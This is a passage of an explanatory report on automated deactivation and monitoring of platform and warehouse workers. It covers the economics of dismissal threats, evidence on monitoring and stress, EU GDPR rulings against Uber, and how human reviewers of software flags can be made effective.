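A blocked driver loses more cash than the usual estimates of hourly earnings suggest. The Texas workers received $16.90 an hour from the apps, including tips and counting waiting time as work. After deducting their expenses and the benefits that employers normally pay for, Human Rights Watch put their median wage at $5.12. But a driver who cannot work saves only some of those expenses. The largest saving is fuel, at $2.76 an hour, while car payments, insurance and phone bills still have to be paid. Ignoring smaller savings such as tolls, a driver who normally works 40 hours a week would lose about $14 an hour, or $565 a week.

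Many workers have little to fall back on. In the Texas survey, 44 of the 127 said they could not cover a $400 emergency, and another 64 would have had to borrow. Independent contractors are generally not eligible for unemployment benefits in the United States. Nearly four in ten of the Texas workers had bought a vehicle specifically for platform work, so losing the account could leave them with debt and no income from the car. Mr Chen said he lost tens of thousands of dollars he had invested in a larger car for Lyft.

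Even a brief mistaken deactivation can cause lasting trouble. In November 2020, the Texas delivery company Favor deactivated a worker whom Human Rights Watch calls Lucy M. for supposedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to show that she had completed it, and Favor restored her account a week later. Favor was her only source of income, and by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

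Sandra C., who delivered groceries for Shipt in Austin, received a message the same month saying that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Screenshots that Human Rights Watch reviewed showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the required online course anyway, because that seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more before she could work again six days later. She estimated that she lost hundreds of dollars.

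The California survey gives the broadest picture of the damage, and all of it is self-reported. Among drivers who had experienced deactivation:

- 86% reported some form of hardship as a result
- 18% said they lost their car, and 12% their home
- 28% had difficulty paying for medical care or insurance
- 24% had difficulty paying for childcare, school or other costs of raising children
- 59% reported feelings of depression, and 57% anxiety
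- 51% reported stress or conflict in the family

These percentages combine people who lost access briefly with people who lost it for good, so they probably understate the harm of permanent deactivation. But drivers who suffered badly were more likely to answer the survey, and some may have been in debt or depressed before they were deactivated. To measure the effect of deactivation, researchers would need to follow similar drivers over time and compare those who lost their accounts with those who kept them.

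## What monitoring and the threat of dismissal do to performance, safety and health

Employers defend data-driven discipline by arguing that people work harder and more carefully when they are likely to lose their jobs for poor work. Economic theory and a study of teachers in Washington DC support part of this argument. Studies of monitoring alone have found little or no improvement in performance, and have more consistently found increased stress.

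### Why a threat of dismissal can raise effort

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, modelled employers who cannot watch their workers all the time. Each worker either makes the required effort or shirks, which in economics means doing less than the job requires. The employer catches some shirkers and dismisses them. If they could immediately find an equally good job, dismissal would cost them nothing and everyone would shirk. Workers make an effort only if the job is worth keeping:

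w ≥ rV + (r + b + q) × e ÷ q

This is the no-shirking condition. The symbols have the following meanings:

- w is the wage.
- e is what the effort costs the worker, expressed in money.
- q is the rate at which the employer catches and dismisses a shirker.
- b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, such as moving house.
- r is the rate at which workers discount future income.
- V is the value of being unemployed, including the prospect of a new job, so rV is the regular income that would be worth as much.

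A shirker receives w but loses the job at the rate b + q, while a diligent worker receives w − e after the cost of effort and loses the job at the lower rate b. The condition gives the wage at which a worker is at least as well off working diligently as shirking. This requires the rate of getting caught, multiplied by what a shirker would lose, to be at least as large as the cost of effort.

Suppose effort costs Owen the equivalent of $400 a month, unemployment is worth $2,000 a month to him, r is 1% a month and b is 2%.

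| Monthly rate of catching shirkers | Monthly rate of wrongly dismissing diligent workers | Lowest monthly wage at which effort pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $2,640 |
| 10% | 0% | $2,520 |
| 10% | 2% | $2,650 |

Owen would shirk at a wage of $2,550 if the employer caught 5% of shirkers each month, but would work if it caught 10%. Catching more shirkers can therefore raise effort without a pay rise.

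In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the employer never mistakes a diligent worker for a shirker. The last row allows for such mistakes. If the employer wrongly dismisses diligent workers at a rate f, the last part of the condition becomes (r + b + q) × e ÷ (q − f). Effort now protects Owen less, because he may lose his job even if he works hard. In the example, an employer that doubles its detection rate but also starts dismissing 2% of diligent workers a month has to pay slightly more than before to get the same effort.

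Even if monitoring is perfectly accurate, employers may do more of it than is good for the economy. Each firm considers only its own costs, but when it hires more people, workers dismissed elsewhere can find jobs more easily, which weakens other firms' threat of dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that under some conditions a tax on monitoring would leave people better off overall.

They also considered making workers pay a deposit that they would lose if caught shirking. The employer would then have a reason to accuse honest workers and keep the money. A platform that withholds a driver's outstanding earnings after a fraud accusation has a similar incentive.

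### The threat of dismissal in Washington's schools

The best test of the theory comes from IMPACT, the evaluation system that Washington's public schools introduced in 2009. Teachers received a yearly score between 100 and 400. For most teachers, classroom observations made up 75% of the score, and usually a school administrator did three of these and a visiting expert did two. Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs immediately. Those who scored from 175 to 249 were rated "minimally effective" and had one year to improve or face dismissal. Those who scored 250 or more faced no sanction.

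Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare teachers who scored just below 250 points with those who scored just above. Teachers with 249 and 250 points are probably about equally good, so a sudden difference in what they do next probably results from the rating.

The threat of dismissal had no clear effect after the first year of ratings. After the second year, roughly 20% of teachers just above the cut-off left, and a low rating raised the departure rate by about 11 percentage points. These departures were voluntary, because the figures exclude teachers whom the district dismissed after a second low rating. Low-rated teachers who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the following year than they otherwise would have, or 0.27 of a standard deviation. That is about half of what a new teacher typically gains in the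 first three years.

The threat of dismissal was probably more credible in the second year, because those ratings arrived in the summer of 2011, when the district first dismissed teachers for two consecutive low ratings. Teachers were also much less likely to get an initial low rating changed on appeal. In the first year 85 of 436 did, compared with three of 303 in the second.

The study does not completely isolate the effect of the fear of dismissal, because low-rated teachers also missed their usual annual pay step. Some who stayed may also have had reason to expect a better year. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a US government service that reviews education research, decided that the 2013 paper did not meet its standards because the paper lacked the information needed to check whether differences between the groups had affected the results.

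A later study, *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019), included more of these checks and found similar effects under a revised version of IMPACT between 2012 and 2016. The threat of dismissal again raised departures by about 11 percentage points, and the teachers who stayed gained about 12 points. The paper describes the evidence for the performance gain as qualified.

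### Replacements and turnover

When low-rated teachers left, pupils generally benefited. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) estimated that replacing low performers who left under IMPACT raised pupils' achievement by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in mathematics. These gains are stronger evidence of better teaching than a rise in teachers' ratings.

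Later recruits did not have the early recruits' advantage over departing teachers. In IMPACT's early years, entering teachers averaged 281 points and departing teachers 271. Dee and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2016, entering teachers averaged 294 and departing teachers 296. The district had already removed many of its weakest teachers, so it had less to gain from replacing those who left. But new teachers usually improve, so recruits who start level with the people they replace may overtake them within a few years.

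In this later period, nearly 20% of all teachers left each year, including 53% of those rated minimally effective and about 10% of those with the highest rating. James and Wyckoff found in *Teacher Evaluation and Teacher Turnover* that effective teachers who left seldom gave the evaluation system as a reason. But according to a summary from the University of Virginia's Batten School, teaching quality suffered when a highly effective teacher left.

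Other American states did not reproduce Washington's results. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, studied state reforms of teacher evaluation and found no average effect on pupils' achievement, with estimates precise enough to rule out an improvement as small as 0.017 standard deviations. Results improved markedly in about six states and fell in another six, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site.

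One possible reason is that few teachers outside Washington had much to fear. Dee and colleagues cite a survey of 24 states, most of which still rated about 95% of teachers effective or better. However, Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that more rigorous systems did better. In the 2023 version of *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, they suggest that states may also have undermined the reforms by making teachers' jobs less secure without paying them more. This fits the no-shirking condition, because people have less reason to work hard to keep a job they expect to lose anyway.

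Ratings can also rise without a matching improvement in performance. In 2011 Chile required public-school teachers with the second-lowest rating to be re-evaluated after two years instead of four, with almost no added risk of dismissal. *Evaluation Scores and Student Learning under Compulsory Teacher Re-Evaluation* (Ainsworth and de Barros, 2026) found that the re-evaluated teachers' scores rose by about one standard deviation, more than regression to the mean could explain. But the reform did not meaningfully improve pupils' test results, and the researchers could rule out gains above 0.04 standard deviations.

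Chilean teachers could prepare for much of the evaluation. The portfolio that made up 60% of their score included a recorded lesson that they knew about in advance. Washington, by contrast, announced only the first of its five observations. Visiting experts there recorded gains similar to those principals did, which makes it less likely that principals were simply protecting colleagues at risk.

### What monitoring does by itself

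*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of work they published in 2022, combined the results of many studies, covering 73 samples and 17,512 people. Many of the studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones. The results of those comparisons follow.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
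|---|---|---|---|
| Performance overall | 37 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Performance of assigned tasks | 26 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Stress and strain | 21 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |

Monitoring has a small effect on overall performance, which could be zero, and a modest but clearer effect on stress. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored people, a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress would make the average monitored person more stressed than about 65% of the unmonitored group.

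Monitoring was more strongly correlated with task performance when employers said it was for safety or administrative reasons (0.20) than when they said it was for appraising performance or preventing losses (0.08). Monitoring without a stated purpose had no detectable benefit. Stress was higher under all three, although the estimate for safety and administrative monitoring was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

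*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a weak correlation between monitoring and higher stress (0.11). Monitored workers were also slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more likely to break workplace norms, for example by wasting the employer's resources. Some may break norms because they feel distrusted, but employers may also monitor more closely where they already have these problems.

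These averages can hide cases in which monitoring helps. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, found that call quality was better when assessments were closer together. Siegel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a target. But their own analysis suggests that targets may worsen the effects of monitoring on stress and job satisfaction.

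The Washington results and the meta-analyses are compatible because they compare different things. Teachers with 249 and 250 points went through the same observations, but only those with 249 risked dismissal, so the study measured the effect of adding a threat of dismissal to existing monitoring. The meta-analyses mostly measured the effect of monitoring itself, sometimes in short laboratory tasks where nobody had a job to lose. In one experiment that Siegel and colleagues describe, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. In the no-shirking model, better detection has no effect on people who lose nothing when they are caught.

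Dee and Wyckoff measured teachers' departures and ratings in Washington, so their results do not show that the threat of dismissal was harmless. The teachers who improved may also have been under more stress.

Workers can also respond to monitoring by finding ways to raise their recorded performance. Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks of Amazon's warehouse workers as "work games", a concept from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. Burawoy worked in a factory where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. Winning relieved their boredom and gave them some feeling of control, while the employer got more output. An Amazon picker who rearranges her tasks to beat the rate may work more efficiently, but scanning printed barcodes may raise only her recorded speed.

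### Speed and injuries in warehouses

Ainsworth and de Barros relate their results to a well-known problem in economics: when an employer measures only some parts of a job, workers may neglect the rest. In a warehouse, the scanner counts the boxes Owen moves but doesn't record whether he bends his knees to lift them. A stronger threat of dismissal for slow work could therefore make him less careful.

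In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee concluded that Amazon's demands for speed were injuring workers. Amazon disputes this conclusion.

A faster pace can cause more injuries even if each movement is as safe as before. Suppose Owen's target rises from 300 items an hour to 400. In nine working hours he would handle 3,600 items instead of 2,700. If the risk per item stayed the same, his risk of injury per shift would rise by about a third. It would rise further if he saved time by twisting instead of stepping, or by lifting a heavy box without waiting for help.

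In this example, injuries per hour worked would rise by a third while injuries per item stayed the same. An employer could accurately report that handling each item was no more dangerous, even though its workers were getting hurt more often.

Comparing Amazon's injury rate with that of other warehouses cannot by itself show that work speed causes the difference, because companies may also differ in their equipment, the weight of their goods, the experience of their staff and how fully they record minor injuries. A better test would compare injury rates for the same jobs in the same buildings before and after a change in targets or penalties. Amazon paused productivity penalties in 2020, but the pandemic changed too many other things for that to be a good test.

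Ranking workers against each other may make the work more dangerous, because even a fast worker then has a reason to keep hurrying. An employer could reduce this pressure by setting a maximum pace for heavy work and not counting items handled faster than that.

### The case for removing drivers quickly

Removing a dangerous driver protects passengers, whether or not it makes other drivers more careful. Uber used this argument in 2026 when it sued New York City over a law that restricts deactivations. The company objected to giving drivers 14 days' notice, saying they could use the time to retaliate against passengers who had complained. It also objected to disclosing passengers' reports of abuse to the accused drivers (Stempel, 2026). The law permits removal for violence, sexual harassment and assault, so in these cases the dispute is mainly about procedure and proof.

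On 1 June 2026, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits alleging sexual misconduct by drivers in nationwide litigation before a federal court in San Francisco. This number does not measure how often drivers assault passengers, because some claims may fail and many victims never sue. It also does not show how many of the accused drivers had earlier complaints against them. This matters because faster removal could have prevented an assault only if the company had some warning.

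An example with invented risks shows why a quick suspension can still be justified on uncertain evidence. Suppose passengers accuse 1,000 drivers of assault and half the accusations are true. If each guilty driver who kept working had a 2% chance of assaulting someone else within two weeks, suspending all 1,000 for that time would prevent about ten assaults. But 500 innocent drivers would lose two weeks' work. If each lost $565 a week, as a full-time Texas driver would, the total would be $565,000, or $56,500 for each assault prevented.

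Many people would consider that justified, but innocent drivers need not bear the loss. The platform could compensate the drivers it clears and treat the expense as part of the cost of safe transport. It would then also have a reason to investigate quickly before deciding whether to close an account permanently.

The same argument is much weaker for late deliveries or low ratings, because a courier who works for two more weeks while the company checks the records is unlikely to hurt anyone. Suspected account sharing falls in between, because an impostor may be dangerous but a selfie check can fail for innocent reasons. Letting the driver retake the selfie a few minutes later would resolve many of these cases at little risk to passengers.

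## What human review adds before a worker is removed

Careful human review can keep many wrongly flagged workers from being removed. In the earlier fraud example, it cut the number of innocent workers removed from 1,980 to 396. But careful review takes time, and a company that wants to save money may have its staff approve every removal the software recommends. In the European Union, the quality of the review can also determine whether a removal is lawful.

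### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators treat this as a prohibition, so workers do not have to object first. Permanent removal clearly has such an effect, because it ends a contract and cuts off income. It is less clear whether a first written warning does, since it may have no effect unless another follows.

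Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's performance, reliability or behaviour. Nadia's rating and Owen's pick rate can both be part of a profile. Article 22 forbids companies from letting software alone impose a serious consequence based on these figures, but it does not forbid calculating them.

A company cannot avoid the prohibition by adding an employee who approves everything. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes European guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the competence and authority to change the decision.

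The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions. A company may leave a serious decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- the law permits it
- the person has given explicit consent.

A platform would most naturally rely on the contract exception, but it would struggle to show that automation was necessary if its staff could make the decision. Consent is also a weak basis, because workers who need the income can hardly refuse.

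Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The timing of a review therefore matters. If an employee properly examines Nadia's case before the platform blocks her account, the decision is not solely automated. If the software blocks her on Monday and an employee looks at the case on Thursday, the block was still automated, and the platform needs an exception to justify it. A review on request also helps only those who know to ask. PPC Land (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for one.

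### When a score counts as the decision

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a human decision-maker may rely on a score. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her only general information and argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

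The court ruled against the scoring agency SCHUFA in December 2023. According to a government letter published by the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the court held that if the outcome of an application depends mainly on an automated score, producing that score is an automated decision, even if a person makes the final decision. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation from either company, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

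Platforms create a similar gap when they buy identity or background checks from another company. If a platform removes nearly everyone who fails a check, the supplier's result may count as the decision. The ruling concerned credit, so courts would still have to extend it to decisions about workers. They would also have to judge how heavily the platform relied on the result, because the ruling set no percentage threshold. A platform that follows 98% of its supplier's results may be accepting them without scrutiny, or the results may be very accurate.

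Software can still select cases for people to examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that public bodies may do this without a specific law, provided they first investigate and address the risk of discrimination and a meaningful human assessment follows. By the same logic, a platform could use a fraud flag to choose whose trips to check, but a flag that also blocks the account does more than select a case for review.

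### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

Several drivers argued before the Amsterdam district court that Uber's software had removed them for suspected fraud. Uber replied that the software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

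The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the evidence on four Uber drivers. The fraud software applied dozens of rules, and under Uber's internal protocols staff then had to look at other facts to confirm or rule out fraud.

The court found that the removals were serious enough for Article 22, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts and they could no longer work through its app. It also found that the software had profiled the drivers. The court then considered what Uber's staff had contributed. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond.

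WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the review team worked in Kraków. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to blocked drivers before deciding whether to make a block permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023, a barrister's note on the judgments).

The fourth driver did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before removing him, so he lost on this point. An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, though it does not guarantee a correct decision. The other three drivers won because Uber could not show that its written procedure had made a difference in their cases. The court did not find that they were innocent of fraud, or that nobody had opened their files.

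The court also decided what information the drivers could demand. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", and that this had to be enough for drivers to understand the reasons for it. The three judgments covered several systems, including those that matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability of fraud.

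Uber argued that this information would help fraudsters evade its checks and competitors copy them. The court replied that protecting trade secrets did not require withholding everything. For example, a company can tell a driver that cancellations and detours counted heavily against him without publishing the exact number that triggers a flag.

But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the text of Article 15 supports a broader reading, and points out that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to explain the software's logic to comply with this rule, even if the software's score prompted the case. The SCHUFA ruling, eight months later, may have reduced this problem, because a score that largely determines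 the outcome can now count as an automated decision.

In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not fully complied and still owed an explanation to two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union that supported the drivers, reports that Uber had given more details only about its human review and had again argued that the decisions were not automated. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 total covers 146 days. The judge refused to cap it and thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. She was satisfied with Uber's explanation to a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

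### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers and did not tell them enough about those decisions. The case began in France in 2020, when the regulator there received a complaint from 171 drivers through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and it examined events between 2018 and 2022.

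For suspected fraud, the violation concerned temporary blocks, such as those for apparent detours. Uber replied that these blocks were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent removal. That does not fully answer the finding, because the driver loses income during the block even if a later review prevents a wrongful permanent removal.

The authority objected to both temporary blocks and permanent removals for low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Sterling that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers the violations affected. The authority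 has not published a total.

Both sides agree that the practices have ended. Uber called them "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber added that its current safeguards include human reviews and appeals.

The authority fined Uber 1.85% of its worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4%, or about €1.78 billion in this case. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was still no final court decision. The amount could change considerably. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the total value of GDPR fines.

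### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as practical help on people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft from March 2025 includes several workplace examples.

In one example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, but a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a delivery company uses customers' ratings to choose which complaints to investigate, and an employee checks whether each complaint is specific and serious enough. A vague complaint may come from a customer who just wants to cause trouble.

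Both reviewers use evidence that the software did not consider. For Nadia, this could be her dashcam video, a record of a road closure or her own account of the trip. California lawmakers have pursued a similar idea, that employers should corroborate software's output before dismissing someone. According to the draft, however, too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, and asking workers for private information can itself harm them.

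Reviewers also need enough time. The draft sets no minimum, because simple cases take less time than complicated ones, but it warns against daily targets. In the fraud example, the software flagged 2,880 workers. One reviewer spending 18 seconds on each case could approve all the flags in about 14 hours. At 15 minutes a case, the work would take 720 hours. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, that comes to $21,600, or about $14 for each of the 1,584 innocent workers they clear, which is far less than a full-time driver in Texas would lose in a day without work.

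Formal authority to overrule the software is not enough if reviewers are unable or afraid to use it. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. In a real case, Poland's public employment service used software to sort unemployed people into categories. Staff could change the results but rarely did. A trainer had warned them that the ministry would check any changes and that they would have to explain themselves.

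An employer can pressure reviewers to approve removals by asking them to justify each worker they clear but not each one they remove. Requiring a short written reason for both decisions would be fairer. A reviewer who has to explain why a worker's 35 minutes of idle time deserve a warning is more likely to ask what the worker was doing.

Requiring two reviewers to agree before the platform removes a worker helps only if they judge independently. In the fraud example, each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the innocent workers as cheats and confirms 90% of the actual cheats.

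| Type of review | Innocent workers removed | Cheats removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,980 | 900 |
| One reviewer | 396 | 810 |
| Two who judge independently | 79 | 729 |
| Two, but the second copies the first | 396 | 810 |

Uber's rule that two employees had to agree could have made a large difference or none. The effect was probably somewhere in between, because some cases look suspicious to everyone and both reviewers see much of the same evidence.

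### Why people defer to software

People often trust software too much, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they were more likely to miss it than students without the aid. They also often followed the aid's wrong advice, even though other instruments contradicted it. The task resembles a review in which most flags seem correct and checking each one is tedious, though the students were not fraud investigators.

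Software can also change what people consider important. The Dutch draft cites a 2021 study by Green and Chen in which 2,140 members of the public decided, among other things, whether to approve government loans. Those who saw a computer's risk assessment became more cautious about risk, so they granted less aid. A fraud score could similarly draw a reviewer's attention to the chance of fraud and away from the harm of removing an honest driver.

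In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied decisions about whether a school should renew teachers' contracts, which are close to dismissal decisions. Unlike in some other experiments, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

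Despite these results, reviewers may still miss the software's mistakes, because people may also defer too much to a human expert. Others distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are, and a prejudiced reviewer can make a fair score worse. In the fraud example, a reviewer who cleared drivers at random would spare some innocent ones but also let some cheats continue.

Explaining a score to the reviewer may not help them catch its errors. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a warning from the EU's data protection supervisor that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system and do not necessarily help them notice when it is unsuited to a case. In a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people used a computer model to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how the model worked were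 worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Seeing a red label reading "potential fraudster" first can influence how reviewers interpret everything after it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests having reviewers judge some cases before they see the software's result, and mixing randomly chosen workers with those the software has flagged. A reviewer who knows that some workers were chosen at random has less reason to assume that each one did something wrong.

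### Checking the reviewers

A company can start by recording how often reviewers overrule the software, but the right rate depends on how accurate the software is. In the fraud example, good reviewers would clear 1,674 of the 2,880 flagged workers, or 58%. If they cleared only 3%, most of the innocent workers would lose their accounts. But if 97% of the software's flags were correct, a 3% rate could be right.

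Test cases can help show whether reviewers accept the software's flags because the flags are right or because they aren't checking. The Dutch draft recommends occasionally giving reviewers misleading data or wrong results to see whether they notice. Suppose a platform plants 50 flags on trips it knows were honest. If reviewers confirm 45 of them, they are probably approving flags without checking, whatever share of all flags they confirm. Test cases should resemble the software's real mistakes, because cases that are too easy would give false reassurance.

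Useful records would also include the time spent on each case, whether anyone contacted the worker, what evidence the reviewer opened and how often an appeal later reversed the decision. Such records could have helped Uber in Amsterdam if they had shown that its staff investigated and cleared drivers. But if a company uses the records to punish reviewers for every mistake, reviewers may become afraid to overrule the software. The draft therefore recommends feedback on accuracy, and penalties that do not discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software.

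### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions based on a contract, a law or explicit consent. The new version would instead list those three grounds as the conditions under which companies may make such decisions.

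The proposal's most important change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove a strong argument against automated deactivation, which is that a platform with a review team does not need to let software decide. The platform would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. That might be easier to show for a brief block during a suspected account theft than for permanent removal over a rating of 4.49.

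According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. The finding that Uber told drivers too little about automated decisions might not have changed, because the duty to inform them comes from a different article. The proposal also keeps workers' right to ask for human intervention after a decision, but by then they may already have lost days or weeks of income.

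The new Article 22 may have a limited effect on platform workers, because the Platform Work Directive separately bans removal by software alone. Employees outside platforms, such as Owen, would be affected more, unless national employment law protects them. In August 2026 the article was still a proposal that needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

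## What workers are told and what data they can obtain

Nadia can send a reviewer the right dashcam video only if she knows which trip the platform is asking about. To contest a decision properly, she needs to know how the system works in general, why it led to this decision about her, and what the underlying records contain.

| Information | Example | How Nadia could use it |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | The platform compares each route with the one its app predicted | Report a closed road at once, before it looks suspicious |
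| Why the platform made this decision | Three long detours led to her suspension | Explain why she made them |
| The records | The GPS trace, predicted route and fare for each trip | Check whether the detours happened |

None of these can replace the others. A clear explanation can be based on a faulty GPS trace, and even with thousands of accurate GPS points, Nadia won't know which rule she is supposed to have broken.

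### A notice the worker can answer

Suppose the platform writes to Nadia: "We have deactivated your account because you violated our community guidelines." Such guidelines can cover anything from fraud to rudeness. Nadia doesn't know which rule she supposedly broke, when she broke it, whether a passenger accused her or whether the platform has mixed her up with another driver. She can only deny everything, which gives a reviewer nothing to check.

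A notice that she could answer might read as follows.

> On 12 March we suspended your account because we suspect that you lengthened trips to raise the fare, which rule 7 of our terms forbids. Our software flagged your trips on 2 February, 20 February and 11 March. On 11 March you drove 14 km, but our app had predicted 9 km, and the passenger paid €8 more. We would not have suspended your account for two detours. The map and times of all three trips are below. No employee has examined your case yet. If you had a reason for a detour, such as a closed road, you can tell us by 26 March and attach any photos or video. An employee who can restore your account will reply within three days.

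Nadia can now reply that the police closed a bridge on 11 March, and the reviewer can check this. She also learns that software suspended her without human review, which may make the suspension unlawful in the EU.

Kumar and Narayanan propose a similar notice, called a "Deactivation Card", for Indian platforms. It would show the rule, time-stamped evidence with sensitive details blurred, and a "Start Appeal" button on the same screen. The button would lead to a list of the proof required, a way to upload it and a tracker with a date for the decision. Their mock-up shows a worker who faces a 72-hour suspension over a selfie that doesn't match, and the worker can see the photo.

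The design fits some of the problems workers reported. One worker said he had been penalised for not wearing the company T-shirt in a selfie, although he was wearing it. If he had been shown the photo with the accusation, he could have pointed out the mistake immediately. Many workers also believed that people made the decisions the app delivered, so a notice should make clear whether a person had looked at the case.

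The card is only a recommendation, and Kumar and Narayanan report no test of whether workers who receive it understand it, appeal more often or win more often. The mock-up allows up to 72 hours for a decision on the appeal, so a worker could win just as the suspension ended, a flaw that a test might have exposed.

### What the GDPR entitles workers to

In the EU, Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR cover all three kinds of information. Article 13 applies to data that a company collects from the worker, such as a selfie. Article 14 applies to data from elsewhere, such as a passenger's complaint. Both require a company that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 to tell workers so without being asked, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

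Article 15 lets workers demand the same information and a copy of their personal data by making a data access request. The company normally has a month to respond and can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

Workers have a right to a copy of their data even if a person made the decision, so Owen could ask for his scans whether software or his supervisor issued the warning. The right to an explanation of the logic is less certain when a person was involved, because in 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court limited it to solely automated decisions.

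The records can still change the outcome. Suppose the platform tells Nadia that her average over 500 ratings is 4.58, just below its threshold of 4.6. She finds in her data that three of the one-star ratings came with complaints about the price, and the platform's rules exclude such ratings. Her average over the other 497 is 4.602, so she keeps her account. She could not have discovered this from a notice that gave only the average.

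A response to a data request within one to three months may come too late for an internal appeal. Foodinho gave its couriers six days to answer a fraud accusation. Unless a platform sends the main records with the notice or pauses the deadline, the worker has to answer before seeing them.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling
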